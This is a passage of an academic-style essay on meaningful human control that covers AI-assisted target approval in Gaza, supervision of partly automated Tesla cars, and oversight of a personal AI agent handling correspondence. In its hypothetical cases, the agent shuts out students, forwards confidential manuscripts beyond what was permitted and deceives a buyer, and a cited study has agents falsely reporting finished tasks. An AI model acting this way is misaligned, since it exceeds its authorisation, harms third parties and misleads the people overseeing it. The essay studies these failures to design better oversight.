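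The experiments also apply less directly to B. than they seem to. Automation bias is a fault in someone who is supposed to judge and could have judged better. Abraham's sources said that the army asked them to treat Lavender's output more or less as an order, and an officer might follow an order while doubting every name on the list. Better training might reduce B.'s bias, but he would still have only 20 seconds for each target.

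B. defended the arrangement. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because the machine "did it coldly". His argument has some force, since grief and anger can also make people unresponsive to reasons. But it supports using software to restrain angry soldiers, not removing the check on the software. A second person who examined the evidence would guard against errors by either the soldier or the software.

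### Who could satisfy the tracing condition?

If Abraham's sources are right, several people in the Israeli army may have had both the technical and the moral understanding that tracing requires, whereas after the Patriot shoot-downs it was hard to find one such person.

The approving officers are the first, and B. was one of them. He knew the error rate, knew that his check could not find wrongly marked men, and by his own account had personally authorised strikes. Even on the strict reading of the condition, he seems to have had the technical understanding, and soldiers generally know that others will judge them for the people they kill. But he had much less power to change anything. He could have refused to approve a name, but he had no time to find out which names to refuse, and someone else could have replaced him.

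The people who set the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths had that power. In a lecture that Abraham quotes, a Unit 8200 commander said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and stressed that people make the final decisions. The clearest candidates are the commanders who allowed the use of the lists after seeing the sample, because they knew roughly how many mistakes to expect, provided they kept track of what happened when the threshold moved. If they lowered it without taking another sample, they no longer knew what the system would do. Quite junior people also made some of these choices. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and that it seemed a serious decision only in retrospect.

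The developers knew things the others may not have known. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said he was bothered that the training data included civil defence workers, which he said made the program more likely to mark civilians who communicated in similar ways. If nobody told the officers who approved targets, his knowledge could not improve their approvals, and the case would resemble that of the Patriot developers who knew about the misclassifications.

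Marta Bo, a legal scholar, argues that control over such systems is spread among programmers, data labelers, analysts and commanders, and that courts should consider the errors of the people and machines as a whole. She cites aviation research that found people kept blaming pilots for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. An approving officer may be in a similar position. He is the easiest person to identify because his name is next to the decision, although others determined nearly everything about it.

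### Was it only a bad policy?

A defender of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can say that none of this counts against their theory. They said from the start that a person in the loop may lack meaningful control, and if B.'s account is true, his approvals are a clear example. The army required a thorough examination of each target in earlier wars, and it says its directives still do. If officers stopped doing this, someone chose a bad policy that could be reversed. Filler similarly argues that any accountability gap in military AI comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. He compares trusting an algorithm without question to ordering fire based on an unverified report, which armies could do long before computers.

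This reply seems right about the theory, but it separates the policy from the technology too neatly. The commander of Unit 8200 had written in a book that people were a "bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. When a program proposes targets far faster than analysts can examine them, the analysts are under pressure to examine them less carefully, and the program's designers can foresee this. In Wood's terms, the program encourages people to offload their will. Bo adds that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons work in much the same way until the moment of attack, and that an army could convert one into the other. The conversion would change very little if the person approves almost every target.

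The theory also leaves open how much checking is enough. It rules out a process that reacts only to the sound of a voice, and it would presumably accept an officer who spends an hour on the evidence, but many real procedures will fall between the two. Even if each approval responds to reasons, the whole campaign may not. Ben Daniel's fiercely critical essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that the laws of war examine attacks one at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the result once an army produces targets by the thousand. The army said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Even if an officer examined each one carefully, someone would still have to judge whether the total was acceptable, and an officer who sees one name at a time cannot do that.

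If the officers' account is accurate, the process responded quite well to the commanders. When superiors demanded more targets, staff lowered the threshold. When the permitted number of civilian deaths fell from 15 to five, B. said, it became really difficult to attack, because the army could no longer bomb a house with the whole family at home. Then the army raised the number again. On this account, humans had not lost control of the strikes, and saying they had would let the commanders off too lightly. Like the cynical commander who knowingly launches a crude weapon, they could be fully responsible for what followed. But the process did not respond to the reasons for sparing a man whom the program had marked by mistake. By B.'s account, the last person who might have noticed those reasons was an officer who spent 20 seconds on his case.

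## Drivers of partly automated cars: measuring tracking and tracing

Partly automated cars matter in a debate that began with weapons mainly because researchers can ask drivers what they understand and what they do. Many ordinary people supervise these cars on public roads every day, whereas outsiders could not question the officers who approved targets in Gaza or watch them work. In a partly automated car, software steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* points out that this calls for skill at supervising rather than handling a car, and that drivers' skills do not match the new demand.

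From 2017 to 2021, a team of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft worked on applying meaningful human control to cars. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) brings together the project's results. To measure tracking, the team first had to say more precisely which human reasons a car should respond to.

### A journey home

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, started from John Michon's 1985 model, which divided driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control, such as steering and braking. They thought the model could count someone as in control just because the car followed her general plan, even if she did not understand how it did so. It also left out everyone except the driver.

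They therefore borrowed from the philosophy of action, especially Michael Bratman's distinction between intentions to act now and intentions to act later, which usually belong to larger plans. Their scale orders reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. Proximal reasons are close to a single act, such as wanting to brake now. Distal reasons are more remote and complex, and affect behaviour only through proximal ones. They include plans and, further away, laws, social norms and values. Only relative distance matters, so a command from Earth would still be a proximal reason for a vehicle on Mars, even though the vehicle might respond about 14 minutes later.

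One movement can have reasons all along the scale. For example, a car may turn right because its driver wants to leave the highway, get home, and be rested for work the next day.

Suppose a driver switches on her car's automated mode. The car merges smoothly, keeps its distance, brakes gently when traffic slows, and responds whenever she touches the wheel or a pedal. It therefore responds almost perfectly to her proximal reasons, such as her intentions to steer or brake. Then a lorry crosses the road while she is looking at the scenery. The sensors miss it and the car crashes, so her plan to arrive safely fails even though the car responded to every input she gave.

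The example resembles a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla Model S. Tesla's defence was that he had not been monitoring the car, which had warned him several times to take the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio agree that the car would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he intended both to hand over the driving and to reach his destination, and the car could not detect that these intentions had come into conflict. It did not detect the lorry, and when he ignored its warnings it had no way of responding, for example by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap.

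So more automation can sometimes give people more control. A car that pulls over when its driver stops paying attention makes more decisions itself, but it serves her plan better. If control meant being in the loop, she would have lost some.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a rule for designers, under which the car should respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, Lucy insists on driving by hand in fog. The car lets her until it swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because driving straight on would have defeated her plan to get home safely. John, who is using his autopilot, reaches the same wreck and wants to drive past. His car takes the controls away, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on these priorities, and say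 that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow.

The problem with the rule is that a more distal reason is not always more important. Suppose a driver brakes hard for a child whom the sensors have missed. Braking conflicts with her plan to be home by six, so a car that applied the rule literally would ignore the pedal. The norm against running people over is more distal still and ought to override the plan, but the car can't apply it to a child it hasn't detected. The rule is safe only when the car knows at least as much as the driver. The scale is still useful, because it requires anyone who claims that a system does what its user wants to specify which of the user's wants they mean.

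### What Tesla drivers told interviewers

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) checked both conditions against users' experience in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*. They reused 103 interviews with people who had two Tesla systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. FSD Beta does more of the driving, including turns at junctions and lane changes off the highway. An earlier paper from the same project, *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), had used the interviews to study only the drivers' perceptions of safety and trust.

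The interviewers recruited people from Tesla groups on sites such as Facebook, Reddit and Discord, and asked participants to suggest others. They looked mainly in North America because FSD Beta was not available elsewhere. Tesla chose FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores. The Zoom interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Suryana and colleagues excluded four interviews in German and analysed the other 99. The interviewers had not designed the questions to test meaningful human control, so the researchers matched the answers to the two conditions afterwards.

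For tracking, they searched for passages about emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and lane keeping. In each passage, they counted the feature as meeting the manufacturer's expectations if it behaved as Tesla describes it, and as meeting the driver's if the driver expressed trust in it or a feeling of safety. Lane keeping and blind spot monitoring met both expectations in more than 80 percent of the passages about them. The other two features were less consistent. One driver said emergency braking had prevented a collision with a car that had stopped suddenly. Others reported "phantom braking", when the car brakes for no reason, and one had to take over to avoid a piece of wood on the highway.

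Drivers sometimes felt unsafe even when a feature worked as designed. One described the car braking hard for a vehicle turning some 200 metres ahead, and worried about being hit from behind. No driver spoke well of a feature that had not worked as Tesla described. This result is less informative than it seems, because a driver who does not notice a fault will describe the feature as working.

For tracing, the researchers took their criteria from Tesla's instructions to drivers. The interviewers had asked whether people typically kept their hands on the wheel at all times, whether they were fully attentive at all times, and whether they stayed prepared to take corrective action. The published questionnaire doesn't include the question about responsibility, but some drivers read it aloud as they answered.

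| What Tesla requires | What drivers said (number who mentioned it) |
|---|---|
| Keep hands on the wheel | Both hands (39); one hand (13); depends on the system in use (16) |
| Stay alert | Watches the surroundings (17); varies on highways (7); depends on the system in use (26) |
| Be ready to correct the car | By the steering wheel (19); by the pedals (10); depends on the system in use (28) |
| Remain responsible | Agrees (19) |

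Suryana and colleagues found that drivers generally knew the systems had limits and needed supervision, and accepted that a crash would be their fault. One expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. But many did not behave as the rules required. When the interviewer asked about keeping hands on the wheel, one answered, "Autopilot no, FSD beta yes". Drivers were most watchful with FSD Beta, which they trusted less, and relaxed with Autopilot on familiar highways. Several put weight on the wheel to satisfy the sensor that checks for hands. The researchers concluded that neither system fully meets the requirements of meaningful human control.

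### How much the interviews prove

The counts are not a reliable measure of how common these habits are. The participants were enthusiasts describing their own driving, possibly in a flattering way, and the researchers did not have a second person check how they had classified the answers. The study counted mentions, so drivers other than the 19 who said they accepted responsibility may have accepted it too. It also kept only themes that at least five drivers had raised. If four drivers had believed that the car could see everything, the results would have left this out, even though a rare misunderstanding can be dangerous.

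The test of knowledge is also weaker than the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand what the system can do. The researchers assessed only whether drivers knew and followed Tesla's instructions. A driver could keep both hands on the wheel for years without knowing that bright sunlight can blind a camera. The interviewers asked whether Autopilot makes driving autonomous, which comes closer to testing this understanding, but the researchers did not use the answers to assess tracing.

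Measuring tracking by how safe drivers feel causes a different problem. One participant trusted the car to keep its lane and so paid less attention to where it was. The study counts this as a success for tracking but criticises such inattention under tracing. A manufacturer could therefore improve its tracking result by making drivers so comfortable that they pay less attention, which would worsen its tracing result. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons, which count for or against an act whether or not anyone is moved by them. A sleepy driver may feel safe and still have good reason to want the car to stop.

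The choice to test drivers is also debatable. Suryana and colleagues tested them because Tesla assigns them responsibility. But an engineer could also satisfy the tracing condition, so drivers' failures alone don't show that the cars fail it. Testing drivers does make sense for assessing control at the moment of danger, because an engineer can't brake the car then.

A driver may not be able to override the car in time. The paper cites a 2023 simulator study by Paula and colleagues in which 78 percent of drivers could not override phantom braking. A driver's sincere statement that she is always ready to intervene is therefore poor evidence that she would succeed. The paper's main finding is that drivers can accept full responsibility for a car and still stop watching what it does. These doubts do little to weaken that finding, because people have little reason to report lapses they did not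 have.

### Turning tracing into a score

Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018) used the literature to quantify how much human behaviour is still involved in driving as automation increases. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) developed this work into a framework for meaningful human control. Such estimates indicate what a system demands of its driver, but not whether a particular driver can meet those demands.

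*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method that comes closer to scoring the tracing condition. The method starts by identifying the components of the driving system, including the driver, the vehicle and the traffic around it. A "cascade" model then evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and produces a score.

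The result of such an exercise depends heavily on how one combines the ratings. The following example uses invented ratings from 0 to 5 and a deliberately simple rule that is not Calvert's. It includes the power to prevent harm, which the imagined retired Patriot engineer lacked.

| Invented example | Knows what the car can do | Can prevent the harm | Accepts responsibility | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
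| Driver | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Engineer | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Best rating in each column | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Tracing requires one person to meet every requirement, so each person's score should be her lowest rating, and the system's score should be the highest of these. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is person *i*'s rating on requirement *j*, the system's score is the maximum over *i* of the minimum over *j*, which here is 2. Taking the best rating on each requirement first, and then the lowest of those, would give 4 and hide the fact that the knowledge and the sense of responsibility belong to different people, the engineer and the driver. An average is also misleading, since the driver averages 3.7 although she barely understands the car.

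The ratings are still judgements and have no unit, but the calculation can help a manufacturer decide what to improve. Training that raised the driver's knowledge from 2 to 4 would raise the system's score from 2 to 4. Another warning screen reminding her that she is responsible would not raise the score, because she already accepts this. Suryana and colleagues likewise concluded that reminding drivers of their responsibilities is not enough.

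### Four properties a designer can build for

A score says little about how to build a better car. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2023), proposed four properties for systems in which people and AI work together:

- An explicit moral domain. Designers state the morally loaded situations in which the system ought to operate. A car maker might decide, for example, that the automated mode should not operate near a school at the end of the day.
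- Compatible representations. The people and the machine have suitable and compatible pictures of the situation and of each other. In the 2016 crash, the driver apparently relied on the car to notice obstacles, while the car's design relied on him to do so.
- Responsibility in proportion to control. A person bears only as much responsibility as her ability and authority to control the system justify.
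- Explicit links to responsible people. Designers connect the machine's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility, for instance by recording who approved a software update and on what evidence.

Proportion between the driver's responsibility and her control is the hardest property for current cars to achieve. Tesla's terms make the driver responsible at all times, but if most people can't override a sudden fault, she has less control than her responsibility requires. A company could correct this by giving her more time and better information, or by accepting more of the responsibility.

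Some designers are trying to build human reasons into the software. In his 2026 dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Lucas Suryana translates these reasons into a form a computer can use. He keeps the existing controller and adds a layer that evaluates the car's planned path against the reasons. The method can make a car's priorities easier to inspect, but it can't justify them, because someone still has to choose the reasons.

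### From roads to weapons and AI agents

The scale of reasons applies easily to other machines because it does not depend on traffic. A weapon may hit the target its operator selected and still defeat the purpose of the mission, and an AI agent may follow an instruction in a way that undermines the plan behind it. The rule that one person must meet every requirement also applies to other machines, because it comes from the tracing condition.

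The measurements are much harder to transfer to weapons. Designers can use settled traffic rules to decide what a car should do in most situations, but armies have no formula for deciding when civilian harm is excessive. Drivers also get quick feedback, since they feel phantom braking at once, and FSD Beta's frequent errors seem to have kept them watchful. An officer who approves the wrong man as a target may never learn of the mistake, so interviews with such officers would miss many of the failures that matter most.

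A driver may die in the crash, but the officer who approves a strike usually faces no danger from a wrong decision, and an AI agent's mistakes often harm people other than its operator. If fear for their own lives does not keep drivers attentive to a machine that is usually right, concern for strangers probably won't be enough for operators who are in no danger. Unlike a car maker, an army can limit shifts, require training and test its operators without warning. The ratings for a weapon should therefore come from unannounced tests and not from what operators say about their own vigilance.

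## A personal AI agent that handles correspondence: whose reasons should it follow?

A driver supervises a partly automated car by watching the road, but people hand their correspondence to an AI agent so that they don't have to read all of it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented example of a research group head whose agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include collaborators, students, journalists and administrative staff, and some of the work they discuss is confidential.

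Over one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a scheduling conflict, an unfamiliar person or a marginal topic. But most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when collaborators and journalists have already filled the calendar. The principal regards teaching her students as one of her main duties and would have objected if she had seen the pattern. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a colleague asks for it and it bears on their discussion. After half a dozen such exchanges, confidential work has spread further than she would have allowed.

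The students are the better example because declining one meeting usually does no harm, so the fault lies entirely in the pattern. Forwarding one manuscript may already be a breach of confidence.

### Approving each step or checking the totals

The principal could approve every action beforehand. If the agent handles 36 items an hour and she needs a minute for each, she will spend 36 minutes of every hour on approvals. Baum and colleagues stress that approval at this rate defeats the purpose of having an agent. If she hurries, she will end up like the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name. Approving each action would also fail to protect the students, because each refusal looks reasonable on its own.

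She could instead let the agent work and review the totals every Friday. Suppose the week's requests for meetings came out like this:

| Invented example | Requests | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 8 |
| Collaborators | 14 | 2 |
| Journalists | 6 | 1 |
| Administrative staff | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 12 (30%) |

If she used to decline about 30 percent of requests herself, the total will not worry her. The breakdown would worry her, but she would ask for it only if she already suspected that students were losing out. By Friday, a student with a Thursday deadline has already gone without advice.

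Checking more often would shorten the delay, and an alert after the second refusal to a student would nearly remove it. But somebody has to decide in advance that refusals to students are worth counting. Baum and colleagues want the principal to make such decisions before the agent starts work.

### The normative agenda

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise automated machinery, divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. People are worst at monitoring because their attention drifts, and monitoring gets harder as the machine does more by itself. Baum and colleagues conclude that a principal should put most of her effort into the work before and after the agent acts.

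A good manager of human staff also sets goals and then judges results. But a human secretary who has worked in a university for years knows that supervisors owe time to their students, and can ask when in doubt. Baum and colleagues think that neither experience nor conversation is a reliable guide for an AI agent, so the principal has to write down her distal reasons, meaning the plans, values and duties that are remote from any single reply. This somewhat understates what language models pick up in training, since any current one could explain why students need supervision. The more serious doubt is whether an agent sorting mail will notice that a particular refusal affects a student's supervision. An inbox is cluttered, and Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models judge neatly presented moral cases well but struggle to pick out what matters in a cluttered context.

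They call what the principal writes a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which in her case might look like this:

- Purposes: what the agent should pursue, and what takes priority in a conflict. It should keep the correspondence moving, but not at the expense of supervision.
- Authorisation boundaries: what the agent may and may not do. It may decline meetings with strangers, and it may not send unpublished work outside the group.
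- Considerations: the values, duties and institutional norms it should weigh when the boundaries do not settle a case, such as her commitment to her students.
- Escalation triggers: the conditions under which it must stop and ask her, such as a request unlike any it has handled before, or a second refusal to the same student.

The considerations are reasons that allow exceptions. The agent may normally decline an unsolicited request from the press, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. No set of rules could cover every case in advance, so the principal states the default and expects to qualify it later. Writing the considerations down also commits her, because students and colleagues can hold her to them.

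An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent act on it. Baum and colleagues name three kinds of mechanism for this: training that makes the agent responsive to the agenda, limits in the software on what the agent can do, and external safeguards, such as monitors that halt the agent or hand a decision back to a person.

The principal then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues call the phases specification, runtime and inspection, and describe the repeated cycle as a spiral because each round should make the agenda more precise. During inspection, she may discover a commitment she never wrote down, such as giving students priority, or cases in which the agent had to choose without her guidance. Inspection also gives other people a chance to object to something she thought acceptable. Rounds range from a quick question during a session to a complete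 rewrite of the agenda when she changes jobs.

At least in the first round, this remedy has the same weakness as checking totals. If the principal realizes that students come first only when she sees that the agent has shut them out, it is too late for those students. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulated runs, which would help. They also point out that much of the agenda exists before she writes anything, because a supervisor's duties come with her position. A university could therefore give every head of a research group a standard agenda that already gives supervision priority, and inspection would only have to catch what is specific to each group.

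The software has to meet some requirements too. It must let the principal express the agenda as reasons, compare the agent's record with that agenda, and change a single consideration without retraining the whole system. A record of a million justifications that no human could read would not be enough. Baum and colleagues suspect that present agents fall short, citing a study in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses until software can meet these requirements.

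### The principal's wishes and her reasons

Suppose one of the students has complained to the department about the principal, and she would be glad never to see him again. An agent that inferred this from her messages could turn down every request he makes as inconvenient. In one sense, it would be responding perfectly to her reasons.

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that "reasons" in the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. Motivating reasons are the ones a person acts on, and on Donald Davidson's influential account they combine a belief with a desire. Normative reasons apply to a person whether or not they motivate them, and most philosophers take them to be facts. In one of Veluwenkamp's examples, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it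 but no normative one. The head of the research group has a motivating reason to avoid her critic and a normative reason to see him.

People who design systems to track human reasons have often used "reasons" loosely, for anything that can motivate behaviour, including intentions, plans and goals. Having the agent follow the principal's distal reasons doesn't solve this, because she can have motivating and normative reasons at any distance from the act. A long-term plan to get rid of a critic, for example, might motivate her without justifying the act.

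Veluwenkamp's case for the normative reading draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory. An addict who takes a drug because she craves it and believes it will satisfy the craving is acting on motivating reasons. But she cannot act on the reasons to stop, such as the better life she could have, so under the theory she lacks control. A hypnotised person also acts on beliefs and desires. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, both would have it. The tracking condition owes much of its plausibility to this theory, so it should also concern normative reasons.

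Reasons internalists, who hold that a person's normative reasons always depend on her motivations, might object. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean the motivations she would have in some idealised condition. On their view too, an agent that followed her actual wishes would be following the wrong thing.

His argument seems right, but it has an awkward consequence for a personal agent. Suppose the principal orders the agent to refuse the student, and it books him in anyway. The agent has responded to her normative reasons, yet few people would say that she controls it. It would be better for the agent to tell her that the order conflicts with her own agenda and leave the decision to her. Her normative reasons would then determine what the agent raises with her, but not what it does.

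### Reasons that hold for everyone

Having argued for normative reasons, Veluwenkamp shows that they cause a problem of their own:

1. An account of meaningful human control should make it possible to say who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking them cannot play that role.
4. So the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

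A reason is agent-neutral if it applies to anyone in the same circumstances, and agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it. My reason to visit my mother is agent-relative if it is that she is my mother, but agent-neutral if it is that the visit will produce a certain amount of happiness, since visiting anyone else would then be equally worthwhile if it produced as much. According to traditional utilitarianism, which holds that people should do whatever maximises happiness, all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

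To support his first premise, Veluwenkamp imagines defining control so that any system that always minimises casualties counts as controlled. This definition would not help anyone work out who was responsible when the system killed someone unjustly, though minimising casualties might be a fine goal. To support the second, he quotes proponents of the framework, including Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who wrote that identifying whose reasons a system responds to helps determine who controls it.

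The correspondence example illustrates the third premise most clearly. On a utilitarian view, the good that supervision does gives the principal a reason to make sure the students get it, and it equally gives that reason to the agent's developers, the university's president and a passing stranger. An agent that responded to this reason would be responding to the reasons of all these people, so its response would not show that the principal was the one responsible. Motivating reasons avoid this problem because the principal's desires are hers alone.

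Veluwenkamp describes three options for defenders of the framework. The first is to deny that all normative reasons are agent-neutral. Many people in the debate treat this as obvious, but it would make a standard for engineers depend on rejecting utilitarianism and many other versions of consequentialism. The second is to return to motivating reasons and give up the support of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. The third, which he finds most plausible, is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. A system would still have to respond to the relevant reasons and facts, whoever's reasons they were, but tracing alone would determine who was responsible.

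The third option fits the Patriot case well, because the failure of tracking showed that the system was faulty but not who should answer for it.

### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues also defend the link between tracking and responsibility by appealing to the principal's roles. She supervises students, works with collaborators, belongs to a university with confidentiality rules, and has a contract with a funder. Each role gives her reasons she would not otherwise have. Perhaps everyone has some reason to want students to get advice, but she has the duty to advise these students because she is their supervisor. Baum and colleagues say that even if a norm's ultimate ground is agent-neutral, the norm enters the agenda through her role, so the reasons in the agenda are agent-relative by construction. They accept that this limits their framework to principals who have such roles.

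Tracking probably does not explain why an agent's actions are attributed to one person rather than another. Suppose two professors supervise the same student, and only one of them uses an agent. When the agent makes room for the student, it responds to a reason that both professors have because of their role. Yet only the professor who set it to work is responsible for what it does with her mail. Baum and colleagues can reply that they mean the role of the person whose delegation the agenda governs. But then the delegation singles her out, and their answer comes close to Veluwenkamp's third option.

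The framework is harder to apply to a principal without a settled role. Imagine a retired man whose agent sells his old furniture online and assures a buyer that a cracked table is sound. The reason not to deceive the buyer applies to everyone, whatever their role. We could say he has the role of a seller, but if selling a table is enough for a role, so is almost anything a person does. If we instead accept that the framework does not cover him, he still seems responsible for the lie in some way, which suggests that responsibility for an agent does not depend on having the kind of role that professors have.

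A better answer might be that using an agent creates a role, as driving does. Drivers have to guard against collisions, whatever their other roles, and anyone who sends an agent to deal with other people would likewise have to guard against its deceiving them. This covers the retired man but gives him much less guidance than the professor gets, because the duties of her position fill most of her agenda, while he has to work out nearly everything himself. Many agents also work for companies or public bodies, and Baum and colleagues say that their analysis does not yet extend to institutional principals or to several people who share oversight of an agent.

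Conflicts between the principal's roles are less of a problem for attributing responsibility than for guiding the agent. A student may need urgent help on the day the funder expects a report. Both duties are the principal's, so the agent follows one of her reasons whichever it serves, but it needs to know which takes priority. Baum and colleagues expect her to settle such conflicts in the agenda as she finds them. She must likewise decide which standard the agent should apply when her own is stricter than her institution's, for example about who may see a draft.

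Some conflicts may have no correct resolution. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that work on the framework has largely overlooked cases in which the reasons, on balance, do not favour a single course. The conflict between the student and the funder may be such a case even if their claims are not exactly equal. If they were equal, any small addition to one side would tip the balance, but the principal might remain undecided even after learning that the student's problem was slightly more urgent than she had thought. The balance of reasons then cannot determine what the system does, so something else will, such as which message arrived first.

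Kozlovski distinguishes three senses of responsibility, using an invented human resources executive, Herbert, who turns down an applicant because of her ethnicity. Herbert is accountable if it is appropriate to blame him. He is answerable if he is the one in a position to explain or justify the decision. The decision is attributable to him if it expresses his own values. If a supervisor's agent chooses the funder over the student because the funder's message arrived first, the choice is hardly attributable to her because it doesn't express her values, though the student can still ask her to answer for it. This lack of attributability is a good reason for the agent to hand such cases back to her, since how she chooses between two defensible options is part of what makes her the supervisor she is.

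### Owing an account without being at fault

Baum and colleagues think the principal can owe the student an answer even if she did nothing wrong. The idea comes from one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who set it out in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024). In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener explains it with a case from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but people would be appalled if he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. On Kiener's view, the child's parents have a right to ask him what happened and how he had tried to prevent it, and he has a duty to reply.

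Kiener proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if two things are true:

- Causation: she caused the harm, or contributed to causing it.
- Obligation: she already had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

He calls the answerability strict because neither condition mentions fault. The term comes from strict liability in law, under which she would be liable even if she proved that she had taken every care. Under strict answerability, that proof is a good answer and protects her from blame. The lorry driver may need to say little more than that he did his best and could not prevent it.

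Kiener's argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when a person fails to do what a reason favours, even with justification, the reason still counts in favour of doing the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had reason to avoid killing the child. Since he cannot undo the death, the next best thing includes acknowledging his part in it and answering the child's parents. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of what people owe one another after such accidents, but doesn't claim to have proved it. It is also the central idea of his book (Kiener 2025).

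David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement was faultless. He also holds that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what one did, and the driver had none because he could not have foreseen the accident. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, since he could take precautions against accidents in general, which is a way of responding to the reasons against running people over. This seems a fair reply about opportunity. But the dispute may be partly about words, since Shoemaker could agree that the driver owes the parents some reply without calling this responsibility.

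In the correspondence example, the principal has an earlier opportunity to take precautions whenever she writes or revises the agenda. If the agent refuses a student eight times, the student can demand an account from her. She may justify the refusals by showing that they were right in a week of urgent deadlines. She may offer an excuse, admitting that the agenda should have treated supervision separately but showing that she could not reasonably have known this. She may show that the agent didn't cause the harm, or that her role didn't require her to prevent it. If none of these is true, she should acknowledge the fault and apologise, and blame may be appropriate. She still owes him an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed his requests.

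Who else must answer depends on what failed. If the principal wrote a careless agenda or never inspected the results, she may be to blame. If she did her part and the software failed to follow the agenda, Baum and colleagues hold that the company that provides it must answer. More than one party may be fully answerable for the same harm. In Kiener's example, Carol wrote software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and Dan fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. The software misreads a gap in the fog, the car accelerates, and the tyres lose their hold. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither person is at fault, but Kiener holds both answerable. He concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

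This is partly a matter of definition. Sparrow was looking for someone who could fairly stand trial, and strict answerability does not identify such a person. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it settles neither liability nor compensation. But it explains why the families of the bombed soldiers should get an account of the attack even if no one could have foreseen it. It also means that neither party can answer the student just by referring him to the other.

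Baum and colleagues go further and claim that writing, inspecting and revising the agenda fulfils the principal's duty to guard against harm, so her role requires nothing more of her. This is too strong if it includes her duty after harm has happened. A supervisor who finds that her agent has shut out a student should contact him before she revises anything, as Kiener's argument from the next best thing would require.

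### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Moral luck is the dependence of people's moral standing on things they do not control. Baum and colleagues admit that an agenda doesn't remove it. The principal no longer relies on the agent happening to treat a message well, but she still needs luck for what she wrote to cover the cases that arise. People may wrongly treat bad luck as a fault and call her agenda inadequate when it merely failed to mention something nobody expected. Baum and colleagues reply that she has to answer either way, and that whether she is to blame depends on whether she could reasonably have anticipated the problem.

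Suppose two professors who head research groups are equally careful and have identical agendas. In one group a student's crisis falls in the week of a large conference, the agent turns him away, and he abandons his degree. In the other no student has a crisis. Only the first professor has to explain herself, so luck determines who must answer for an outcome, though not who deserves blame. That is acceptable if explaining oneself is not much of a burden. In practice people who have to explain a bad outcome in public often get blamed for it, since a gap in an agenda looks obvious once someone has been harmed by it. The distinction between answering for an outcome and being to blame for it would need protection. A university could help, for example, by investigating such cases without assuming that anybody was careless.

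The opposite danger is an illusion of control. Agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions can make it look as if someone is in control when no one is. A busy professor could sign off an inspection every Friday without reading it, much as some Tesla drivers hung weights on the wheel. Baum and colleagues say that their requirements make this easier to detect but do not rule it out, and that the professor remains answerable even if her paperwork is complete.

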